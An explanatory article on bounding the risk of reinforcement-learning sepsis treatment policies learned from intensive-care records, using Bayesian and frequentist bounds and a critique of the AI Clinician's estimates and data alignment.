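# Bounding the risk of AI treatment decisions when patient dynamics are only partly known

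## How treatment is modelled as a series of decisions, and what the model leaves unknown

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, uses the results of earlier actions to learn a rule for choosing new ones. In medicine, the actions are treatments. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, found 21 studies from 2010 to 2019 that applied the method to intensive care, 16 of them on drug dosing. The agent usually learns from the records of patients whom doctors have already treated, because it is not allowed to experiment freely on patients.

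From those records the agent has to estimate what each treatment does to each kind of patient. Because the records are limited, the estimate is partly wrong, and where it is wrong the agent may recommend a treatment that kills the patient. Bounding the risk means computing a number that the true chance of harm should stay below, and stating how reliable that limit is. The number is often easy to compute, and most of the difficulty is in the assumptions behind it.

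### A septic patient as a chain of decisions

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. The review *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* cites estimates of 21.4 million sepsis-related deaths worldwide in 2021 and a hospital mortality of 41.9% among patients treated in intensive care. The two treatments that matter most here are intravenous fluids, which are salt solutions that add volume to the bloodstream, and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening blood vessels. Norepinephrine is usually the first vasopressor given.

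Doctors have not fully settled how much fluid to give or when to start a vasopressor. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's current guidance, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), suggests fluid first and a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low, but rates the evidence for that order as very low in certainty. The review *Sepsis* cites two trials, CLOVERS and CLASSIC, that found no significant difference in mortality between restrictive fluid strategies and their comparators. Doctors therefore make different choices, and an agent can learn something from the differences.

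A woman in intensive care may still have low blood pressure after her first litres of fluid. Her doctor can give more fluid, start a vasopressor, do both, or wait. Some hours later the doctor checks her blood pressure and blood tests and decides again, and this repeats until she leaves the unit or dies.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard way to model a series of treatment decisions. Its states summarise the patient's condition at each decision, its actions are the available treatments, and its rewards score how things turn out. For every pair of state and treatment, a transition table has a row of probabilities, one for each possible next state, that add up to 1. Liu and colleagues compare these probabilities to a prognosis. A policy is the rule that picks a treatment in each state, much as a clinical protocol does. "Markov" refers to the strong assumption that the next state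 depends only on the current state and treatment, so the state must include anything in the patient's history that still matters.

The modeller has to choose the time step, actions, states and reward. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, a study of breathless patients, uses one decision a day, two actions (give the diuretic or don't), and states that are clusters of similar records. The reward is 100 if the patient goes home alive, −100 if the patient dies, and 0 otherwise. One of the ventilator studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed used ten-minute steps. Coarser states put more patients in each row of the table, but they also group patients who may respond differently.

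### Value and risk

The value of a state under a policy is the total reward that a patient starting there can expect, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. It obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here r(s) is the reward in state s, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks treatment a, P(s′ | s, a) is the entry in the transition table, and the sum runs over all treatments and all next states. *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation* (Valdettaro and Faisal, 2024) sets the reward to 1 for recovery and 0 for death in a model of sepsis, with γ at 0.999, so value is very close to the probability of survival. The set-up comes from the AI Clinician, a sepsis policy learned from hospital records.

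Risk is the probability of reaching a bad outcome, here death, within a stated number of decisions. This follows *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023), which defines risk for agents in general as the chance of entering an unsafe state within *m* steps of taking an action. For a single step, the risk is the "death" entry in one row of the transition table. When survival is the only reward, value and long-run risk carry nearly the same information, but they can diverge when the reward includes anything else. The ventilator study penalised each extra hour on the machine, and under a reward like that a policy could in principle gain value while more patients died.

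### Ten patients and no deaths

Suppose the hospital's records include ten earlier patients who were in the woman's state when a doctor started a vasopressor. By the next decision, seven had improved, three had stayed the same and none had died. (These numbers are invented.)

The plug-in estimate uses these frequencies as the true probabilities, which are 0.7 for improving, 0.3 for staying the same and 0 for dying. The estimated death risk is therefore 0, however far ahead the agent plans. For example, if patients who stay the same get the drug again and those who improve are out of danger, the risk of death within two decisions is 0 + 0.3 × 0 = 0. This is the chance of dying at the first decision plus the chance of staying the same and then dying at the second.

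Planning makes this worse because the agent chooses treatments with low estimated risk. Suppose twenty rarely used treatments each kill 10% of patients at a single decision, and each has been given to ten patients. For any one treatment, all ten patients survive with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so about seven of the twenty will have no recorded deaths. An agent that compares plug-in estimates will pick from those seven.

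Clinicians have long known a simpler form of this problem. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that when none of *n* patients has had a complication, the upper limit on the risk is still roughly 3/*n*. This "rule of three" would give 30% for the ten patients here, but Eypasch and colleagues restricted it to more than 30 patients, so a group of ten needs an exact calculation.

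### From counts to a posterior

The Bayesian approach starts from a belief about the row of probabilities and updates it with the counts. Write *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ for the probabilities of improving, staying the same and dying. A Dirichlet prior gives each possible row a density proportional to

p₁^(α₁−1) × p₂^(α₂−1) × p₃^(α₃−1)

where the three α's are positive numbers that the modeller chooses. If the true row is (*p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃), the probability of seeing seven improve, three stay the same and none die is proportional to *p*₁⁷ × *p*₂³ × *p*₃⁰. Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, and multiplying powers adds their exponents. The result has the same form as the prior, with α₁ + 7, α₂ + 3 and α₃ + 0 in place of the old α's. So the update is bookkeeping: each observed patient adds 1 to the parameter of the outcome that followed, as Mitta and colleagues show for one transition at a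 time. The α's themselves behave like imaginary patients whom the agent has already seen.

With one imaginary patient per outcome, the prior is Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) and the posterior is Dirichlet(8, 4, 1). Writing α₀ for the sum of the parameters, 13 in this case, the mean and variance for outcome *i* are

mean = αᵢ / α₀

variance = αᵢ (α₀ − αᵢ) / (α₀² (α₀ + 1))

The mean death risk is therefore 1/13, or 7.7%. The standard deviation is almost as large, at 7.1 percentage points, because ten patients provide little information about the risk.

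An upper bound on the death risk depends only on the split between death and survival. Combining the two survival outcomes gives the death risk a Beta(1, 12) distribution (the beta is the Dirichlet with two outcomes), so the probability that the risk exceeds *x* is (1 − *x*)¹². Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper credible bound, *x* = 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or 22.1%. Given the prior and the ten records, the death risk is below this bound with probability 95%.

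The agent should compare treatments using the posterior mean of each risk. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, point out that the mean is the probability that the next patient has the event, and they warn against replacing it with the upper bound for the sake of caution. Their example is Smith's newborn daughter, who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had tested about 13,000 babies without a false positive. Her chance of having the disorder was 5.3% when they used the posterior mean as the false-positive rate, but 1.8% when they used the 95% upper bound, so the cautious figure made the danger look smaller. Similarly, if the agent inflates the risk of the vasopressor but not the risk of more fluid, it will steer patients towards fluid, whether or not fluid is safer. The upper bound is still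 useful for deciding whether a treatment is well enough understood to recommend at all.

The prior deserves more scrutiny than its simple form suggests. Before any data, Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) gives a mean death risk of one in three at a single decision, which is far too high for a patient who faces many such decisions and usually survives them all. Using half an imaginary patient per outcome instead of one seems just as neutral, but it changes the mean after ten survivals to 4.3% and the bound to about 16%. The list of outcomes also affects the bound. If the modeller records only "died" and "survived", with one imaginary patient each, the bound after ten survivals is 23.8%, as Winkler and colleagues report.

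One remedy is to build existing knowledge into the prior. For example, 167 patients had received a new X-ray contrast agent without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the risk of 1.8%. A prior centred on the old agent's known rate of 0.15% reduces that bound to 0.11%, about sixteen times lower. This approach seems right for one drug and one side effect, but it is harder to apply to a transition table with thousands of rows, because no panel of doctors will state an honest belief about each row.

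### Why the confidence bound is different

There is a way to bound the risk without any prior. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, ask how large the true risk could be before an unbroken run of survivors became implausible. If the risk is π, then *n* independent patients all survive with probability (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives

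π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of ten patients is harmed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the risk of harm is 25.9%. If the true risk were that high, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no harm in ten patients.

The confidence bound uses the Bayesian formula with 10 in place of 12. The 12 includes two imaginary survivors from the prior, one who improved and one who stayed the same, and they account for the whole gap between the 25.9% confidence bound and the 22.1% credible bound. But the confidence bound is not just a credible bound with a slightly more pessimistic prior, because the two bounds mean different things.

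The credible bound is a statement about this row of the table, given these ten records, and it is only as good as the prior. The confidence bound instead describes how the procedure performs over repeated use. If many hospitals each drew ten patients from the same population and computed a bound this way, using the corresponding exact formula when there are deaths, the bound would cover the true risk in at least 95% of them, whatever that risk is. The procedure gives no probability that the bound of 25.9% at one hospital covers the true risk, because that risk is a fixed number and the bound either covers it or doesn't.

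The credible bound and the confidence bound give different guarantees, and neither implies the other. If the true risk is 23%, ten patients will all survive 7.3% of the time. Whenever that happens, the credible bound is 22.1%, which is below the true risk, so it fails more than 5% of the time. The confidence bound covers the true risk in those same cases, but it can't use what doctors know about vasopressors from other sources. A regulator who wants a known error rate across many products has reason to ask for the confidence bound. Someone deciding how to treat one patient probably wants the posterior, if they can defend the prior.

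With more patients the argument fades, as long as nobody dies:

| Patients, all surviving | Plug-in risk | Posterior mean | 95% credible bound | 95% confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 7.7% | 22.1% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 0 | 3.0% | 8.9% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.97% | 2.89% | 2.95% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.10% | 0.30% | 0.30% |

For a single best estimate without a prior, Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5*n*), which gives 4% for ten patients with no observed events. They also warn that combining several upper bounds compounds their pessimism. This matters for treatment because the risk over a whole stay is calculated from many rows of the table, and using the 95% bound in every row assumes that all the risks are at the high end of their plausible ranges at once.

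### Chance and ignorance

The woman's prospects are uncertain in two ways. Even a doctor who knew the transition table exactly could not say whether she will live, because the outcome still depends partly on chance, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the table, and more data from the same population can reduce it. Valdettaro and Faisal separate the two with the law of total variance, which splits the variance of the outcome into two parts that add up to the total. The epistemic part is the variance of the expected outcome across the plausible tables, and the aleatoric part is the average of the variance within each table.

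In the running example, death at the next decision counts as 1 and survival as 0. The total variance is 1/13 × 12/13, or 0.0710. The epistemic part is the posterior variance of the death risk, 0.0051, and the aleatoric part is the other 0.0659. Not knowing the table therefore accounts for only a fourteenth of the uncertainty about this one patient.

The epistemic part of the variance matters more when the agent treats many patients. If the agent starts the vasopressor in a thousand such patients, their individual luck mostly averages out, and the aleatoric part of the variance in the share who die falls to a thousandth of its size. The epistemic part doesn't shrink, because the agent uses the same mistaken row for every patient, so this part now makes up about 99% of the variance. An error in the policy also affects patients at every hospital that installs it, whereas a doctor's mistaken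 belief about vasopressors harms patients on only one ward.

### What the records leave out

Of the gaps in the model, the arithmetic above can measure only the one caused by too few observations. By Carter and Woolson's formula, 59 patients without a death bring the 95% upper confidence bound on the risk of death under 5%, and 299 bring it under 1%. Finer states and more treatments spread the same patients over more rows, so some rows will always have few patients.

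Unrecorded causes are a harder problem because they don't show up in the bounds. Suppose the woman's state includes equal numbers of sturdy and frail patients, and the record lacks whatever distinguishes them. The vasopressor kills none of the sturdy patients and 40% of the frail ones, but doctors can see the difference and give it only to the sturdy. The records will then show no deaths among treated patients, however long the hospital collects them. After 10,000 treated patients, both bounds are 0.03%, yet an agent that gives the drug to everyone in that state would kill 20% of them. Both calculations assume that the next patient faces the same chance of death as the recorded ones, which is false here because the doctors chose whom to treat using information missing from the record.

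The example is simplified, but researchers have reported the problems it illustrates. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, a study of steroid treatment, lists control of the infection's source, antibiotic decisions, clinicians' judgement and earlier treatment among the things its data may not fully capture. It also acknowledges that the strict Markov assumption is unlikely to hold for patients with sepsis. Two patients may have identical readings this morning even though one is recovering and the other is getting worse, and a model that defines the state by this morning's readings puts both in the same state.

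Patients may also differ from those in the records because they come from somewhere else, a problem known as population shift. Sepsis is prone to this problem. In *Using the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines in Practice*, Azevedo, Myatra and Hammond (2026) describe it as a heterogeneous syndrome rather than a single disease, and note that its causes and mix of patients differ in hospitals with fewer resources. If the ten patients came from one intensive care unit and the woman is in another, the 25.9% is still a correct confidence bound for the first unit. Ten thousand more records from that unit would tighten the bound without showing whether it holds for her. Bounding her risk requires either data from patients like her or an assumption about how far the two units can differ.

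## The AI Clinician: a sepsis policy built on raw counts

The best-known agent for treating sepsis, the AI Clinician, relied on plug-in estimates. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, estimated a transition table from intensive care records and computed the policy that scored best on it. They reported that this policy's value was, on average, reliably higher than that of doctors' own decisions. Later researchers copied much of the agent's design. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, list eleven later sepsis studies, nine of which kept its four-hour time step.

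### From hospital records to 18,750 rows

The records came from two American databases. MIMIC-III, which covers one teaching hospital in Boston, supplied 17,083 admissions with sepsis. Komorowski and colleagues used 80% of these (13,666) to build the model and the other 3,417 to choose among candidate policies. For a final test, they used 79,073 admissions from 128 intensive care units in eRI, a database owned by Philips.

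The AI Clinician used up to 72 hours of data from each patient around the onset of sepsis, divided into four-hour steps. Each step was described by 48 variables, such as age, vital signs, blood tests and drugs received. The k-means clustering algorithm then sorted the steps into 750 groups with similar readings. It places 750 centres among the data points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, and moves the centres until the groups stop changing. These groups became the states, along with two end states for death and discharge.

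An action combined the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose over four hours. Each had five levels (none, or one of four dose ranges), giving 25 possible actions. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step.

To fill in the table, they counted how often each next state followed each state-treatment pair, and divided by the total for that pair. With 750 states and 25 treatments, the table had 18,750 rows. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) reported an average of 14.42 steps per record in a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The 13,666 patients therefore supplied about 197,000 transitions, or between ten and eleven per row. An average row held about as much evidence as the ten patients in the running example. Many rows held less,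 because doctors use some treatments far more than others.

In the publicity article *AI Clinician Can Aid Doctors in Treating Sepsis Patients*, senior author Anthony Gordon says the system learnt from 100,000 patients. The two databases together contain roughly that many, but the researchers used most of those patients' data only to test the policy.

Komorowski and colleagues knew that estimating the effects of rare treatments was dangerous, so they restricted the agent to treatments that doctors gave fairly often and dropped transitions that appeared fewer than five times. But five is a low threshold. If all five patients survive, the 95% upper confidence bound on the risk of death is still 45.1% by Carter and Woolson's formula. Even that bound assumes five independent patients, but one patient who stays in the same state for several steps can supply several of the five transitions.

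They also sensibly excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those decisions no longer aimed at survival. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, warn that agents can learn to copy doctors who withdraw treatment from dying patients. One agent they audited lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, although rising lactate is a sign that a septic patient is getting worse.

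### Solving the table as if it were exact

Policy iteration, the algorithm that produced the policy, starts with random treatment choices and uses the Bellman equation to compute each state's value under them. In each state it then switches to the treatment with the highest expected value, recomputes the values, and repeats until no switch helps, which yields the best possible policy for the table.

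By this stage the counts are gone, so the algorithm treats a row of probabilities estimated from six transitions the same as one estimated from six hundred. It therefore tends to pick treatments whose recorded patients happened to do well by chance, as in the earlier example of twenty rarely used treatments. The threshold of five reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

The finished policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. In eRI, doctors gave patients a vasopressor 17% of the time, while the AI Clinician would have given one 30% of the time.

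### Judging a policy from other people's decisions

It would be irresponsible to treat patients with the new policy just to see how many survived. Off-policy evaluation instead tries to estimate survival under the policy using data from patients whom doctors treated in their own way. Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have done.

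Suppose 100 patients face a single decision. Doctors give 20 of them a vasopressor, and 18 survive. They give the other 80 fluid, and 64 survive, so overall survival is 82%. A new policy would give the vasopressor to 80% of such patients and fluid to 20%. Each vasopressor patient gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each fluid patient gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The estimated survival under the new policy is

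(18 × 4 + 64 × 0.25) / (20 × 4 + 80 × 0.25) = 88/100 = 88%

The answer is right only if the state includes the doctors' reasons for choosing a treatment, as the earlier example of sturdy and frail patients showed. If the state leaves out those reasons, the weights magnify the bias.

The price of reweighting is a smaller sample. If *w*ᵢ is the weight of patient *i*, the usual measure is the effective sample size:

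ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

With equal weights, this is the number of patients. In the example it is 100² / (20 × 16 + 80 × 0.0625), or about 31, so the estimate is about as uncertain as one from 31 equally weighted patients.

Doctors make many treatment decisions for each sepsis patient, and the weights from those decisions multiply. A patient who gets the vasopressor at two decisions has a weight of 16, and one who gets fluid both times has a weight of 0.0625. If the same disagreement between doctors and policy recurs independently at every step, each decision divides the effective sample by 3.25. After five decisions, 100,000 patients give an effective sample of about 276. After fourteen, the expected effective sample is one patient for every 15 million real ones.

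The AI Clinician's case was harder still, because its policy picks a single treatment in each state. One disagreement would have reduced a patient's weight to zero. Komorowski and colleagues softened the policy so that it took its preferred treatment 99% of the time and some other treatment 1% of the time. This keeps every patient in the calculation, but those whose doctors chose a different treatment can have very little weight. For example, if doctors give the preferred treatment to half the patients in some state and a particular alternative to 40%, receiving the preferred treatment multiplies a patient's weight by about 2, and receiving that alternative multiplies it by about 0.001. This assumes that the 24 alternatives share the 1% equally.

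If doctors agreed with the policy half the time, independently at each of fourteen decisions, one patient in 16,384 would match it throughout. The MIMIC-III test set had only 3,417 patients. The real number of matches is probably higher, since treatment often stays the same from one step to the next. But then the patients who match throughout will tend to be those whose treatment never had to change, and they may not resemble the rest.

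Evidence from another disease shows how extreme the weights can become. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluates policies for clot-preventing drugs after a stroke. In one analysis, 44,894 patients had an effective sample size of 93.6, or 0.21% of the total. A commonly recommended minimum is 10%. The largest single weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴.

More complex estimators only partly help. Doubly robust methods reduce the variance by combining the weights with a model's predictions, but *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that they still depend on the effective sample size. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) tries four modern estimators from this family on sepsis data and judges the whole family unreliable for the problem.

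### A lower bound from a handful of survivors

Komorowski and colleagues used the bootstrap to put confidence bounds around their estimate of the policy's value. The bootstrap draws a new set of patients from the test set, with replacement, and recomputes the value. After many repetitions, the value that 95% of the results exceed serves as a lower confidence bound.

The researchers built 500 models from different random selections of the MIMIC-III data and kept the one whose policy had the highest 95% lower bound on its estimated value. After a few models, the best lower bound already exceeded the 95% upper bound for the doctors. On the eRI data, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the chosen policy and 56.9 for the doctors, on a scale from −100 to 100.

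Choosing the highest of 500 lower bounds undermines the guarantee. If each bound fails 5% of the time, about 25 of the 500 will exceed the true value of their policy, and the selection favours those. The test on eRI addresses this objection because eRI played no part in the choice, but it doesn't address the concentration of weight on a few patients.

A bootstrap of the ten patients who all survived draws ten survivors every time, so its 95% upper bound on the death risk is 0. The exact 95% upper bound is 25.9%. The bootstrap can only redraw outcomes already in the data, so when a few survivors have most of the weight, it returns a narrow range around complete survival.

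The published figures appear to fit this pattern. A full 72-hour record has 18 steps, so discounting shrinks a survivor's reward to 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or 84.3. Shorter records shrink it less, so 84.3 is the lowest score any survivor can have. It is also the lower quartile of the AI policy's estimates on eRI, and the upper quartile is 87.7. For the doctors, the same arithmetic with eRI's hospital mortality of 16.4% gives a value of 56.6 if every record runs to full length, close to the reported 56.9. The simplest explanation for the AI policy's figures is that most of the weight fell on patients who survived.

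Taken literally, the estimate implies that better dosing of two familiar treatments would prevent most deaths from sepsis. Komorowski and colleagues noted that all attempts to develop new sepsis treatments over 10 to 15 years had failed. If the effective sample were only ten, the exact bound on the death risk would be 25.9%, higher than the mortality under the doctors.

The reply defends the bootstrap by citing earlier work that found it accurate with less data than exact methods and safe enough for high-risk uses. It also repeats the original paper's warning that the estimator, and therefore its confidence interval, may be biased. The earlier findings may hold when many patients contribute to the estimate. But the bootstrap needs less data because it assumes that the sample already contains the outcomes that matter, and when the effective number of patients is small, this is the assumption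 most likely to fail.

### The dispute with Jeter and colleagues

In a 2019 critique, Jeter and colleagues questioned whether the AI Clinician learns optimal strategies. Their most telling observation was that, in most runs, the estimator rated a policy of never giving any drug higher than the doctors' policy.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that the estimate for the zero-drug policy is meaningless because it effectively uses only patients who received no drugs, and those are the healthiest. They denied that the AI policy benefits in the same way. It recommends more vasopressor than doctors give, so the patients whose treatment matches it are not simply the untreated ones. This is a fair answer to the specific charge, but in making it they concede that the estimator can give a bad policy a high score because of which patients it includes. Their reply doesn't rule out other forms of this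 bias in the estimate for the AI policy.

The critics also asked for evidence that the transition table fitted the data. In response, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records, and the average simulated stay was 14.51 steps, compared with 14.42.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the counts nearly guarantee it. If 22.5% of recorded patients die, about 22.5% of simulated patients will also die in a simulation that starts patients where the records start and moves them between states at the recorded frequencies. This holds even if the Markov assumption is false, because the numbers of patients entering and leaving each state balance in the records and therefore in the model. Safety depends on whether the transition probabilities are right for the treatments that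 the AI Clinician would use more often than doctors do, and simulating the doctors' policy barely tests that.

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues report that doctors chose the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and they offer this as evidence that the agent sticks to familiar options. In the other 237 states, almost a third, doctors chose the recommended action at most 5% of the time.

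Another argument for the AI Clinician was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its advice. Severity of illness alone could produce this pattern, since the sickest patients often receive extreme doses, which are far from any moderate recommendation. As acknowledged in the reply, the original analysis also averaged the gap between given and recommended doses over each patient's stay, so someone who received a litre of fluid more than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

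Some of the criticism did not apply to the original AI Clinician. Jeter and colleagues had tried to reproduce the results with their own model and 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. As Komorowski and colleagues point out, this leaves out the decision of whether to start a drug at all, so the attempt is weak evidence about the original. They also rejected an unflattering example of one patient's treatment because it came from the critics' model. The two sides disagreed less about safety than the tone of the exchange suggests. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues call the AI Clinician a proof of concept, acknowledge that it may have learnt some incorrect decisions, and insist that it needs prospective testing before doctors use it.

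### Treatments paired with the wrong moment

The most damaging problem in this line of research may be a timing error that neither side raised. Shengpu Tang, Sonali Parbhoo and colleagues described it in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, and Emory University summarises their findings. The error arises when researchers divide a patient's record into time windows and give the state and the treatment in each window the same index. The state summarises readings from the whole window, but the treatment happens during it, so the model treats the drug as a response to readings, some of which were taken after it was given.

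A patient might have low blood pressure at 8:00, get a vasopressor at 9:00, and have normal blood pressure by noon. With the faulty pairing, the agent learns from her case as if doctors had given the vasopressor when her blood pressure was already normal. Sun and Tang fix this in their own experiments by pairing the state at the end of one window with the treatment in the next.

A hypothetical example shows the effect on the counts. Doctors treat 2,000 patients who have low blood pressure at 8:00, giving 1,000 of them a vasopressor and the other 1,000 only fluid. Patients whose pressure is still low at noon are more likely to die later in their stay.

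| Treatment after 8:00 | Patients | Deaths | True risk | Pressure still low at noon | Deaths among these | Risk in misaligned row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor | 1,000 | 48 | 4.8% | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Fluid only | 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% | 400 | 68 | 17% |

The vasopressor is safer for patients with low blood pressure, but the misaligned rows include only patients whose pressure stayed low, and the vasopressor looks worse in that group. An agent that relies on these rows will choose fluid.

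More data narrows the agent's confidence interval but does not correct its error. With a hundred times as many patients, the 95% confidence interval for the vasopressor's risk in the misaligned row runs from about 19.4% to 20.6%. That interval is accurate for patients who failed to respond to the drug, but the true risk of giving it to a patient with low pressure is 4.8%.

The opposite error is more dangerous. The 800 patients who responded to the vasopressor are counted in the row for normal pressure, and eight of them die. With a hundred times as much data, the 95% upper bound on the risk in that row would be 1.06%. But none of these patients had normal pressure when the doctor started the drug, so the bound is for a treatment that nobody in the data received. A Dirichlet prior on the same rows would not help, because it adds imaginary patients to the counts without moving the real ones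 to the correct row.

Tang and colleagues found the error in 80% of the papers they examined on reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment, and Tang acknowledges that it affected their own work. The AI Clinician summarises vital signs and drug doses over the same four-hour periods, so it would have the same error if it paired each summary of vital signs with the doses from that period. According to Tang and colleagues' analysis, a policy trained on misaligned data would overtreat or undertreat patients in nearly half of the states. In simulations, that policy left mortality unchanged, whereas one trained on correctly aligned data lowered it by 8–10%.

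That last figure comes from a simulator built on clinical records, so it has the usual weaknesses of a model-based estimate. The evidence for the flaw itself is stronger, since the flaw follows from the order of events. The flaw is also easy to miss, because the policy's scores look excellent if the test data have the same misalignment.

Even with correct pairing, the length of the window matters. Within a four-hour window, a doctor may respond to a change that happened too late to be included in the previous window's summary. Sun and Tang compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours. Policies with one-hour and two-hour windows did best overall when the estimate of the doctors' behaviour stayed fixed during training, although the ranking varied with the learning method. The drawback of shorter windows is that each stay contains more decisions, so more importance weights are multiplied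 together.

### Exact answers about an estimated table

The AI Clinician's model also became a standard test for learning algorithms. In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas rebuilt it from about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients as a public table with 716 states and 25 treatments. They removed the discount, so a policy's value is the probability of survival, and raised the minimum number of recorded uses for including a treatment in a state from 5 to 20. If all 20 patients survived, the upper confidence bound on the risk of death is 13.9%, compared with 45.1% if all 5 survived. If an agent picks an excluded treatment, the model uses the average result of the permitted treatments in that state.

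On this table, the best possible policy keeps 88% of patients alive, while the doctors' estimated policy and a policy that picks treatments at random both keep 78% alive. Random choices do as well as the doctors' partly because the table excludes treatments doctors rarely gave, which limits the harm a random choice can do. Doctors may also choose treatments for reasons the states leave out, which would make their choices look random. Either way, a model in which doctors do no better than chance is a poor guide to how many lives a new policy would save. Choudhary and colleagues say that nobody should use the model to guide medical practice.

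The table is fixed and fairly small, so a computer can calculate the outcomes of any policy on it without sampling. Gross (2026) does this in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* using a model checker, a program that computes the probability that a system ever reaches a given condition. A policy fixes the treatment in each state, which leaves one row of the table per state, and the checker solves the resulting equations.

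Gross illustrates the method with a toy model. One treatment leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to a second state with probability 0.7. From the second state, the patient survives with probability 0.8, so total survival is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. The only alternative treatment kills 60% of patients and sends the rest to the second state, so total survival is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. No policy in this model can therefore achieve a survival probability above 0.86.

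Gross contrasts such exact probabilities with the AI Clinician's importance-weighted estimates, which vary from sample to sample and carry no formal guarantee. The contrast is correct, but importance weighting estimates, however badly, what would happen to patients, while the model checker computes probabilities on the assumption that the table is right. If the table contains the plug-in row for the ten patients in the running example, the checker will prove that the risk of death within two decisions is exactly 0.

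Verification is more useful for finding faults in a policy. Gross trained one that achieved the highest survival possible on ICU-Sepsis, then removed its inputs one at a time to see which affected its decisions. The policy relied mainly on the doses the patient had already received and much less on the patient's changing condition. Such a policy could score perfectly on ICU-Sepsis and still fail on patients whose clinicians had different treatment habits.

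### Evidence from outside the records

After the 2018 paper, the AI Clinician's developers planned to trial it in UK hospitals. Such trials are rare. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reviews 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 in which agents learned from existing records. Three studies tested their models prospectively in people and two in a simulated environment. The other 45 used only historical data, on which a misaligned policy can look excellent.

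*Influence of AI Information on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a doctor's freedom to reject these systems' advice, which developers often mention, is a limited safeguard. In this randomised experiment, 228 critical care physicians received six written sepsis cases with AI information in different formats. Their decisions moved towards the AI's advice, but the quality of the decisions did not change significantly. Physicians found poor advice easier to correct when it was given directly and with fewer options.

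## The same sepsis records with a Dirichlet prior

Valdettaro and Faisal rework the AI Clinician's planning problem with a posterior over the whole transition table, so that rows with few records stay uncertain. They keep the AI Clinician's 752 states (including the two end states), its 25 treatments and its minimum of five recorded uses for a treatment. But the method needs a prior for every row, and in a table this large the prior can influence the results more than the patient records do.

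### Solving many tables instead of one

Each row gets its own Dirichlet posterior, as in the running example. A computer draws one set of probabilities from each row's posterior, and together the draws form a complete table that is plausible given the records. The computer repeats this many times.

For a fixed policy, each drawn table has an exact solution. Let T be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to every other when the policy picks the treatments. The Bellman equation becomes a set of linear equations with the solution

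v = (I − γT)⁻¹ r

where v lists the values of all the states, r lists their rewards and I is the identity matrix. The variance of the outcome has a solution of the same form:

var = (I − γ²T)⁻¹ u

Here u lists, for each state, the variance that one step adds because the patient may move to a state with a higher or lower value.

The average of v across the drawn tables is the posterior expected value. The variance of v across the tables is the epistemic part of the uncertainty, and the average of var is the aleatoric part. This extends the earlier split for one decision to a whole stay.

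The running example can be solved by hand. Suppose again that patients who improve are out of danger and those who stay the same get the vasopressor again, this time until they improve or die. Ignoring the discount, survival in any one table is V = p₁ + p₂V, so V = p₁ / (p₁ + p₃). A draw of (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) gives 92.3% survival, and a draw of (0.65, 0.20, 0.15) gives 81.3%. Across all draws from Dirichlet(8, 4, 1), survival follows a Beta(8, 1) distribution with a mean of 8/9. The risk of eventually dying is 11.1%, compared with 7.7% at the first decision.

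The total variance is 0.0988, of which 0.0099, or a tenth, is epistemic, up from a fourteenth for a single decision. The share grows because the agent keeps returning to the same uncertain row, so any error in that row repeats.

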